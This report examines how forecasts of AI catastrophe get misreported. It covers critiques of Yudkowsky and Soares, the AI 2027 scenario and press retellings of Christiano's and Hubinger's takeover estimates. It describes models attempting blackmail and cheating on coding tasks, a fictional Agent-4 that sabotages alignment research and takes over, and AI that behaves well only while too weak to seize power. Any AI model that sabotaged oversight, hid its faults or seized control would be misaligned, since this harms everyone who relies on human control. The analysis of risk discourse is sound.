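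Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing AIs. Barnett and colleagues list six cases from the book's online supplement, including a model that attempted blackmail, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and models that cheated on programming tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human, and that such behaviour is rare. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendly behaviour of most chatbots because developers trained them to display it. By that reasoning, they argue, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

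If misbehaviour raises the probability of a theory, good behaviour must lower it, but the amounts can differ. Suppose the theory of alien drives predicts harmful behaviour in 5% of tests and a rival theory predicts it in 1%. One harmful result multiplies the odds in favour of alien drives by five, while one harmless result multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. It would take about 39 independent harmless results to cancel the harmful one. Results from one model are not independent, since a single training process produced them all, so the authors can consistently treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence, but not as no evidence. If a theory of human-like drives predicts the same misbehaviour just as strongly, the six cases don't favour alien drives at all.

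MIRI had already published an answer to the demand for tests, arguing that the difficulty of testing is part of the danger and no reason to dismiss the claim. An AI that can't take over has good reason to behave well, whatever its goals, so its behaviour shows little about what it would do if it could take over. MIRI compares this to judging whether a candidate would abuse power by watching him play a board game. Researchers could develop a theory of how training behaviour carries over to real power, but they could test it fully only once, when failure might mean extinction.

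That answer assumes a sharp break between AIs too weak to take over and AIs that would certainly succeed. Barnett and colleagues see a continuum. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and expect AIs to pass through a similar stage in which people can notice and correct faults. They add that repeated correction of this kind made OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to a related objection with a comparison to hostile dragons raised as slaves. How slowly the dragons grow up hardly matters, they argue, because one day they will be strong enough to kill their owners.

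The comparison assumes that the dragons stay hostile, which Barnett and colleagues dispute. But slow growth doesn't guarantee safety if the AIs learn to hide their faults as they become more capable.

### When "current techniques" would end

Even a perfect test of today's methods would not show how much they can change before the thesis stops applying. Raemon concedes that the book is "slightly unclear" about this. He takes "current techniques" to mean any training that grows an AI so opaquely that developers can't make a reasonably confident guess about how powerful the next one will be and how it will handle unusual situations. On this reading, steady progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, would not be enough to make the thesis stop applying.

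Greenblatt objected that this lets defenders of the book switch between two claims. One is that superintelligence built directly from scaled-up present methods would kill everyone, which is easy to defend. The other, which he thinks the authors intend, is that everyone will die on the present course unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. He asked whether the condition would still hold after a million AIs, each somewhat smarter than a human, had spent the equivalent of 100 years working on the problem. Oliver Habryka replied that anyone was unlikely to get that much work out of AIs without first slowing development. Greenblatt then gave his best guess, based on modelling he called rough, that a fiftieth of that work, or 20 years by 100,000 AIs, would remove most of the risk.

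Soares doubts that large amounts of work by weaker AIs would add up to a solution, partly because people couldn't tell which proposals were right. But he wrote in his exchange with Shlegeris that if such work led to a new kind of AI that people could understand, that "would be a different and more-hopeful situation". Another commenter took little comfort in the mere fact that methods will change, since the new ones might be worse. They might be, but the thesis includes no forecast for other methods, good or bad.

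The vagueness of "current techniques" would do the most harm if people decided only afterwards which methods it covers. If somebody built superintelligence and nobody died, a defender of the book could always say that the methods must have been unlike today's, which would make the thesis true by definition. Raemon's reading avoids this because developers could apply it beforehand. They would write down how capable their next model will be and how it will act in unusual situations, then train it and compare. If their predictions kept coming true, their methods would no longer count as "current techniques".

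## AI 2027: a scenario with two endings read as one prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a date for superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares did not. It tells a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, with one ending in which AI kills everyone in 2030 and another in which people stay in control. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who made it more readable. Nine months after it came out, they published later dates for some of the milestones, and newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity.

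### The story and where it branches

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AIs to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. In February 2027 China steals the company's best model, and by March OpenBrain has a new one that writes code better than any human programmer. By September a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

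Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. The older AIs that monitor it find signs that it is sabotaging alignment research. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this, and a committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to stop using the model. The evidence is circumstantial, and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind.

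In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. Governments come to depend on the successor, and its robots and factories spread. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a single one, not knowing that both rivals are misaligned. In mid-2030 the new AI finds people an obstacle to its expansion and kills them with biological weapons.

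In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland summarised the slowdown ending. In it, the company slows down a little and switches to a safer way of building AI. This works, although a lead of a few months leaves little time to check. Humanity survives, but most people may have little say in what happens next. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander expected successful alignment to concentrate power by default in at most a few dozen technology executives and American officials, which he thought could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

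### What the authors claimed for it

The group that chose RCP8.5 attached no likelihood to it. *AI 2027*, by contrast, presents its scenario on its website as a "best guess" and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It also calls the scenario "one of many possible futures", and the printed version warns that "much of this is guesswork". Journalists who called it a prediction had some justification, but many of them misreported what it predicted and how confidently.

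The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode), not the date by which they thought it had a 50% chance of having arrived (the median). The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls in 2029, and she sees an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027.

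Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began but had moved to 2028 by publication. His co-authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander explained at the launch that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested thinking of the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which AI develops faster than in about four out of five futures.

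AI 2027 gives no probability for either ending. Its authors wrote the race ending first, choosing what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then returned to the branching point and wrote the path they thought most likely to leave humans in control. When the host of AXRP remarked that they considered the race ending more likely, Lifland did not dispute it. He said they had added the second ending partly to work out what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem more confident than they were.

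Presenting two endings side by side can also lead readers to think they are equally likely. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the researcher Max Harms called the race ending the only realistic one and wrote that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland partly agrees. AI 2027's authors tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment during a pause of two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic. A journalist who described only the race ending was therefore closer to their view than one who treated the two endings as equally likely.

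The extinction is still a conditional forecast. It depends on AI automating AI research, on that AI being misaligned, on people carrying on despite the warnings, and on the AI then choosing to kill them. Lifland puts the last step alone at less than 50%, since keeping people alive would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, and he recalls that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Suppose one of them had given a 40% chance that AI would develop as quickly as in the story, a 60% chance that, if it did, a misaligned AI would take over, and a 50% chance that this AI would then kill everyone. The probability of extinction on the story's schedule would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12%. The first two figures are invented, but Lifland's real forecast also implied that extinction on that schedule was unlikely. His median for AGI at publication was 2031, so he thought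 it more likely than not that AGI wouldn't exist by mid-2030, when everybody dies in the race ending.

### One path and a class of paths

Events are very unlikely to follow the AI 2027 scenario exactly. If a scenario has twenty details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all twenty come true is about 1%. AI 2027 has hundreds of details, and some are much less likely than 80%. For example, the authors had to choose specific goals for the misaligned AI, and Lifland recalls giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

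A scenario can still represent a class of futures that resemble it in the ways that matter. The class in which a misaligned AI takes control soon after automating AI research includes versions with a different company, theft or weapon, or with no weapon. The probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities of all those versions, so it can be large even though each one is tiny. People confuse the specific scenario with the class when they dismiss the scenario because its details are improbable, or when they think its details make the danger more likely.

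Choosing the most likely event at every step does not produce a representative path either. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, even though it has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years, so the story will be too calm. AI 2027 includes some surprises to try to avoid this, although each one gave critics something improbable to point to.

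Lifland and his coauthors therefore had to decide which features of the story were meant to represent the class of scenarios. Lifland says they tried to choose the most likely option for the large questions, such as timing, whether AI would be misaligned and how involved governments would get, and filled in the rest knowing that the specifics were improbable. Readers could not easily tell the two kinds of detail apart, because the story narrates a committee vote in the same tone as the automation of research.

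### How the ending was postponed

Some early coverage kept the condition. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column in The Star from the week AI 2027 was published, described "a detailed fictional scenario" of what could happen if AI systems surpass human abilities.

The larger distortions came in January 2026, after the AI Futures Project had released a new forecasting model with later dates. A Guardian story, which also appeared in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, correctly reported that Kokotajlo now expected it to take longer before AIs could code on their own, but summed this up by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It said the scenario "envisions" unchecked AI development leading to humanity's destruction. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent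 AI* (2026), published on 7 January, said the scenario "predicted" that destruction. By 19 January, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc., opened by stating that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario's April 2027, OpenBrain's safety team is testing a new model, and humanity survives for three more years even in the worse ending.

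All three articles expressed the condition in a single adjective, "unchecked" or "uncontrolled". Readers can easily miss it if they take "unchecked AI development" as a description of how companies already work rather than an assumption that might fail. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* did better by describing the alternative ending, in which humanity survives.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the articles implied the authors had been confident about 2027, compared their old most likely year with new medians or similar figures, and attributed to Kokotajlo a default forecast on the model's website that used Lifland's assumptions. All three complaints are about dates rather than the missing second ending, although a delay in automated coding doesn't indicate whether people survive it.

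The post also gives the two men's medians for the arrival of AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication. Many months after the correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported a seven-year delay, from 2027 to 2034.

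### The forecasts move forward again

By the time Voss wrote that, in October 2026, AI Futures Project had been shortening its timelines for months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

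The biggest change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

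All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The new forecast is also conditional. It assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, so they hope the condition will fail. But the post's full title says it looks as if the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement of AI, "Will Happen in 2027 After All". If companies do slow down, readers who remember only the title will count this as another failed prediction, as happened with the CDC's projection for Ebola.

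### The year and the detail

In 2025, Harms expected people to look back on the scenario and think it had been too fast. He wished the authors had warned of this more visibly, since one of their warnings was in a footnote. That November, seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the introduction about the most likely year and their medians. Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to a stronger focus on timelines than they had anticipated. Some readers fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median.

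Other critics object to the story itself. According to eWeek, the neuroscientist Gary Marcus dismissed the grimmer scenarios as speculative fiction that distracts from present harms such as misinformation, and others feared that dramatic dates would make people fatalistic or encourage companies to race. Experiments have also found that vivid detail can make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

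The authors wrote a concrete story because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". Writing out each step made them notice questions they had overlooked, such as how little time the slowdown ending left for alignment. The story also reached people who would not have read an abstract argument. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario, which it described as a report "predicting dire outcomes".

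Concrete predictions are also easier to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but anyone else can repeat the check, which would be impossible if they had written only that AI might soon become dangerous.

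These benefits come from the detail, whereas the errors of January 2026 were mostly about the date and the ending. A title without a year would have kept nearly all the benefits and given journalists less reason to report a missed deadline. The group still put a year in the title of its next major publication, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). Kokotajlo said in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The year 2040 is when superintelligence would arrive if governments and companies agreed to delay it.

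## The takeover and extinction estimates of Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger

Readers can check what *AI 2027* assumes by going back to the story, but a probability from an interview or a social media post comes with a clause of explanation at most, and sometimes the expert means it without any condition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has given both conditional and unconditional estimates since 2023, and reporters have often mixed them up. He used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices. That same week Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the rival company Anthropic, gave a probability of human extinction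 without stating any condition, and a news site added one.

### One interview, two headlines

In April 2023 Christiano told the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. He also said the chance of doom might rise to about 50-50 "shortly after you have A.I. systems that are human-level". Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) quoted both remarks and put the lower figure in the headline. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used only the top of that range. The full headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave 50%. Someone who saw only the last two headlines might have thought Christiano had changed his estimate between interviews.

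Christiano's 10–20% estimate was for an AI takeover with mass death. His 50% estimate was for doom of any kind, and only for the period after human-level AI exists. The Independent kept this condition, reporting a 50/50 chance of doom once AI reaches human ability. Al-Sibai changed the condition to AI passing "the human sentience threshold", but Christiano had been talking about what AI systems can do. A system could match people at every job and feel nothing, so the two conditions might be met decades apart.

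On 27 April, before most of the headlines appeared, Christiano published a post that set out his figures separately. He explained in the comments that he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. The articles in Fortune and The Independent came out six days after the post.

### What "doom" included

The post gave three main estimates. By "powerful AI" Christiano meant AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

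| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build; 7% by smarter AI which those systems build later |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from an AI takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from an AI takeover; 9% from extinction by other causes; 15% from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

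The 46% is close to the "50-50" from the podcast, and more than half of it involves no AI takeover. Christiano expected powerful AI to speed up change of every kind, so people might soon destroy themselves with some other technology or commit themselves to something foolish. He wouldn't call such a disaster "from AI", though he doubted the distinction would comfort many people. TechRadar's headline therefore attributed to AI a lot of risk that he had attributed to people.

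The ten years in the second and third rows start when somebody builds powerful AI. A reader in 2023 who wanted the chance of disaster by 2040 would also have needed Christiano's probability that powerful AI would be built before then.

These figures are easy to combine wrongly, even though Christiano separated them carefully. Dividing 11% by 22% seems to show that half of all takeovers would kill most people. But as one reader pointed out, the 11% counts only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no time limit. The mistake is probably small here, because Christiano thought nearly all the takeover risk fell within those ten years. He also asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and suggested treating each figure as having half a significant digit.

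### Takeover if nobody tries to prevent it

When a reader asked whether the estimates assumed any effort at prevention, Christiano answered that they were "all-things-considered" and so included his expectation that people would do their best. In another comment, he put the chance of a takeover by AI that people build at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid one, compared with 15% overall. If people continued not to try indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely.

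His two figures imply that he thought complete neglect was at most 30% likely, because a 50% chance of takeover under that condition would otherwise make the overall figure higher than 15%. He probably thought it much less likely than that, since he found it hard to say what complete neglect would mean. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI that obeys its owners, and it isn't obvious whether that work counts as an effort to avoid takeover. He called this "a pretty serious ambiguity".

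The ambiguity also affected a disagreement in the comments. A reader had put the chance of catastrophe above 95% if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano compared this with his own 50% and concluded that they really disagreed about how hard the technical problem is. The reader then explained that the estimate assumed that whatever people try turns out to be insufficient, given the actual size of the risk. That assumption almost guarantees a very high figure, since insufficient measures will, barring luck, be followed by disaster. The two may well have disagreed about the technology, but the 45-point gap doesn't measure by how much.

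### The estimates of late 2026

Christiano's most widely reported estimates come from the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, while anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would still count it as a takeover if nobody died, because it would end human self-determination.

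He then said that if developers build AI as fast as they can and in the easiest way they can, the odds of a takeover are "something like a coin flip". A week later he discussed shorter periods on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who published the transcript. The table adds the overall estimates Christiano gave in September, as reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026).

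| When | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of human control | 1 year | None | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of human control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| November, Toronto | AI takeover | 3 years | Developers build as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| November, Toronto | AI takeover | 3 years | Realistic policy responses | "exceptionally high" |
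| November, podcast | AI takeover | 1 year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November, podcast | AI takeover | 1 year | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them much | "significantly more" than 10% |
| November, podcast | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | Nobody slows down | about 1 in 3 |

The coin-flip estimate is at least the third figure near 50% that Christiano has given. In 2023 he gave one for doom of any kind after human-level AI and another for a takeover if nobody tried to prevent it. A reader who searches for his name and "50%" could find any of them.

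Christiano's overall figure for one year seems to have risen from 4% in September to 10% in November. Some of that is probably a real change of mind. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he points to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to METR's finding about the speed of AI progress. But his November wording, "more like 10% than 1%", is a statement about orders of magnitude. 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only 2.5 times 4%, so 4% is already nearer to 10% by that measure. He could therefore have used the same words in November even if his September estimate had not changed.

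### Whether the numbers are consistent

Christiano gave Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, about 10% for the coming year and then said that the risk would be significantly higher at full speed. The 10% must therefore already allow for some chance that developers slow down. Suppose he thought full speed as likely as not. By the law of total probability, the risk at full speed could then be at most 20%, since half of 20% already accounts for the whole 10%. It would reach 20% only if slowing down removed the danger entirely. If slowing down left a risk of 4%, the risk at full speed would be 16%:

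0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.10

The less likely Christiano thought full speed was, the higher his estimate of the risk at full speed could be. If he thought full speed 90% likely, that risk could be no higher than about 11%, which hardly anyone would call significantly more than 10%. If he thought full speed only 25% likely, the risk could be as high as 40%. So his two remarks are consistent only if he sees a fair chance that developers will hold back. Dellinger reports that Christiano said in Toronto that he did not expect companies like OpenAI to build as fast as they can.

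As a second check, if the coin flip meant a 50% risk over three years at full speed, and the risk were the same in each year, it would be about 21% in the first. Christiano told the audience that much of the risk comes later, which implies a lower figure for the first year. A first-year risk between 10% and 20% would fit everything he said about full speed.

Christiano's estimate for superintelligence also fits, more loosely. If its one-in-three chance assumes the same speed, and if only superintelligence could take over, a 16% risk of takeover means that a takeover happens in roughly half of the futures in which superintelligence arrives within the year. Patel writes in his summary of the interview that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. But less capable AI might also take over, and a takeover might come well after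 superintelligence arrives, so this shows only that the figures are compatible.

The November figures don't include an overall probability for three years. It must be at least the roughly 10% for the first year alone, and at most 50% if full speed is the most dangerous course. His September estimate of 15% is within that range, but he gave it before the developments that alarmed him in the autumn. Anyone who quotes 50% as his overall forecast is using the top of the range.

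### How the press retold the coin flip

The Futurism article *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) is one of the least accurate retellings, though it quotes Christiano's condition most fully, including the words "in the easiest way we can". Wilkins opens by suggesting that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Those were the worst odds Christiano offered, given for the most dangerous course he described, and they covered three years. In the podcast released the same day as the article, his estimate for one year implied about a 90% chance of avoiding a takeover.

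The headline's "dead or enslaved" comes from a social media post by Buck Shlegeris, not from Christiano. Shlegeris, who criticised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year AI would stop people from going about life normally. They might be dead or enslaved, he meant, or suffer collateral damage from a major war or the release of a bioweapon. Dellinger quoted the post under Shlegeris's name, a few paragraphs below the remarks from Toronto. Wilkins cites Dellinger's article but ran the quotations together as if Christiano had said them all.

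A day later the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал repeated the mistake. Its article *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026) wrongly credits Christiano with the 20%, although its first sentence correctly ties the coin flip to the fastest path of development.

Wilkins then asks why people who believe such things wouldn't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls", and finds Christiano's words hard to square with his seat on OpenAI's board. The seat is easier to understand once the condition is restored. Someone who thinks the odds of a takeover depend heavily on how fast companies build has a reason to join a board that might slow one of them down. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. A board member may not be able to bring that about, but that would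 not mean his beliefs and his job contradict each other.

Wells reported the lectures accurately, including the condition, but according to the article's subtitle, a top researcher had said that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano's numbers don't support that claim. He gave a takeover only even odds even at full speed, and he called mass death after a takeover reasonably likely. If that means 60%, the chance of a takeover in which many people die is 30% over three years at full speed, and lower overall.

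The subtitle may be based more on another line from the lecture, that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". If a listener had a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident and no more than a 20% chance of dying from any other single cause, this would be true, but the listener would still probably die of something else. In Newsweek, Gibbs (2026) changed "most people in this room" to "you" in the headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The claim is doubtful for very old readers, but the headline didn't drop a condition, because Christiano hadn't stated one. Field (2026) didn't drop one either when she reported in *‘Sock puppets’*, for Forbes Australia, that he saw a high risk of takeover within three years. She didn't mention the coin flip, so she didn't need to state its condition.

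Constantin's headline for The Next Web, which put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, doesn't contain an "if" either, but it is fair because the 10% was Christiano's overall figure. In the article she reported the higher risk if developers race ahead, and the one-in-three chance of superintelligence unless the industry slows. A reader checking for lost conditions can't simply look for the word "if", because a missing condition is an error only when the forecaster stated one.

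Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the condition on the coin-flip estimate, writing that there is a 50% chance things end disastrously "if we press ahead as fast as we can". He left out the three years and replaced takeover with the vaguer "disastrously". He also treated the one-year figure as conditional, putting it at more than 10% if developers don't slow down significantly. He thought they probably wouldn't, so his conditional and overall figures would be close.

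A small financial news site gave the clearest account of which figure was conditional. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) includes the condition in its headline and states that the three-year figure "is not an unconditional probability". However, it changes the condition to labs failing "to take proactive steps". This covers more cases than Christiano's condition, because laboratories could take no precautions and still be slowed by a shortage of chips or money. It also puts the whole burden on the laboratories, whereas Christiano hoped that governments would intervene too. Changing the condition matters less than omitting it, but a reader of EconoTimes might conclude that a few voluntary measures would be enough to avoid the 50% risk.

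### A condition that Hubinger didn't state

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

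Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quoted the post for the San Francisco site SFist. But her opening sentence gave Hubinger's view as a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the future, "without proper safeguards". Hubinger didn't include that condition. He estimated the risk over the next decade as he expects it to go, including whatever safeguards he thinks people will manage to put in place.

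Adding a condition about safeguards makes Hubinger's forecast sound milder. Suppose a reader of Maxwell's sentence thinks there is a 50% chance of proper safeguards and expects them to cut the risk to 1%. The reader would calculate an overall risk of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%, or 5.5%, and believe that Hubinger would roughly agree. But Hubinger's overall figure was above 10%, which on the same assumptions about safeguards implies a risk above 19% without them. Maxwell's sentence understates both Hubinger's overall forecast and the conditional one it appears to report. It also changes "more than 10%" to 10%, which makes his lower limit look like his best guess.

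Adding "without proper safeguards" is understandable, because Hubinger's next sentence was about the lack of a plan. But he gave that lack as a reason for his forecast, not a condition on it. The phrase also suggests that proper safeguards exist and companies need only use them, when his complaint was that nobody at Anthropic yet knows how to align a superintelligence. He may have had some unstated assumption in mind, as most forecasters do, but nothing in the post points to this one.

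Other outlets reported the estimate without a condition. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), keeps "more than" but omits the decade. Axios kept the outcome, the number and the period, and reported the lack of a plan as a separate fact.

In the same few days, a news report dropped two conditions from a statement by Christiano. Axios kept both, quoting his expectation that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without "more robust alignment". In that case, he continued, "most people could die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes only "most people could die", as a warning in its own right. A sentence earlier it mentions a "meaningful risk" of losing control, so a careful reader could guess at that condition. It omits the other,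 that people build superintelligence without better alignment. A reader who followed both stories that week would have thought Hubinger's forecast was weaker than it was and Christiano's stronger.

### Lists of p(doom)

Many people see these numbers in lists of expert estimates. Axios set Hubinger's figure beside three others to show that his view wasn't unusual. Hinton had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is the highest of the four, but he may not be the most worried about extinction, because a future can go really badly without killing everyone. If only a third of his 25% were for extinction, his figure for it would be about 8%, which is below Hubinger's. Only Hubinger's estimate came with a time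 period, so even his and Hinton's, which are both for extinction, can't safely be compared. The list does support Axios's modest point that prominent people in the field take the danger seriously, and the article warns that "doom" is a catch-all.

A much longer list, in a collaborative online encyclopedia, gives the p(doom) of 39 people in a single column, ranging from about 0% to 99.999999%. The outcome, period and condition are given in footnotes, if at all. In November 2026 the list still had Christiano at 50%, his figure from May 2023. A footnote explains that this refers to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of powerful AI. The footnote also gives about 20% for human extinction, but Christiano had written that most humans die. Another list, from March 2023, had him at 10–20%. The two lists used different outcomes, so anyone comparing them would wrongly think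 he had become several times more pessimistic that spring.

Differences in conditions can also hide agreement. The encyclopedia gives 20% for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 50% for Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the footnotes, Irving's number applies only if somebody creates superintelligence, while Bengio's already includes a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade. If all the risk in Bengio's estimate came from AI of that kind, his conditional figure would be 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 40%, and the gap between the two estimates would shrink from 30 points to 10. Some of the remaining gap may come from the difference between human-level AI and superintelligence, or from the three years between the estimates.

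Hinton's row has two figures, and neither adds a condition to the other. His all-things-considered estimate is 10–20%. His "independent impression", which is what he would think if he set aside the opinions of others, is above 50%. Someone could quote the higher figure accurately to make Hinton sound alarming, but the lower one is what he believes after listening to his colleagues.

The strangest entry is the encyclopedia's p(doom) of 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The range comes from a 2022 essay in which he considered what would happen if developers built transformative AI very soon. He said that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in that case under 10% or over 90%, because he found such views overconfident. The encyclopedia presents these limits on other people's confidence as his own estimate. The March 2023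 list used 50% as his figure and noted that it answered "a somewhat related question".

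## Experiments on why people drop conditions

A forecast often reaches readers through a press officer, a journalist and, increasingly, a language model that summarises the journalist's article, and any of them can drop a condition. Researchers have studied all of these steps, but mostly with other qualifications, such as error ranges, warnings that a correlation may not be causal, and reminders that an experiment used mice. None of these studies gave people a forecast with an "if" and later tested whether they remembered it. Whether the results also hold for conditions must therefore be inferred, and that inference is safer for some studies than for others.

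### What forecasters mean by "projection"

In 2008 Bray and von Storch, two researchers at a German coastal research institute, tested whether climate scientists distinguish projections from predictions as the IPCC does (*CliSci2008*, 2010). They invited authors from climate journals and staff of research institutes, at 2,059 working email addresses, and received 375 responses (18%). They used whatever lists were convenient, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

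In the IPCC's usage, the most probable outcome is a prediction and a merely possible one is a projection. *“Prediction” or “Projection”?* (2009) reports a survey that asked whether "a description of the most probable outcome" best defines a projection or a prediction, and asked the same about "a possible outcome". About 29% of respondents chose "projection" for the most probable outcome, and about 20% chose "prediction" for a possible one. Bray (2013) repeated the questions five years later and reported shares of 28% and 16% in a blog post of the same title.

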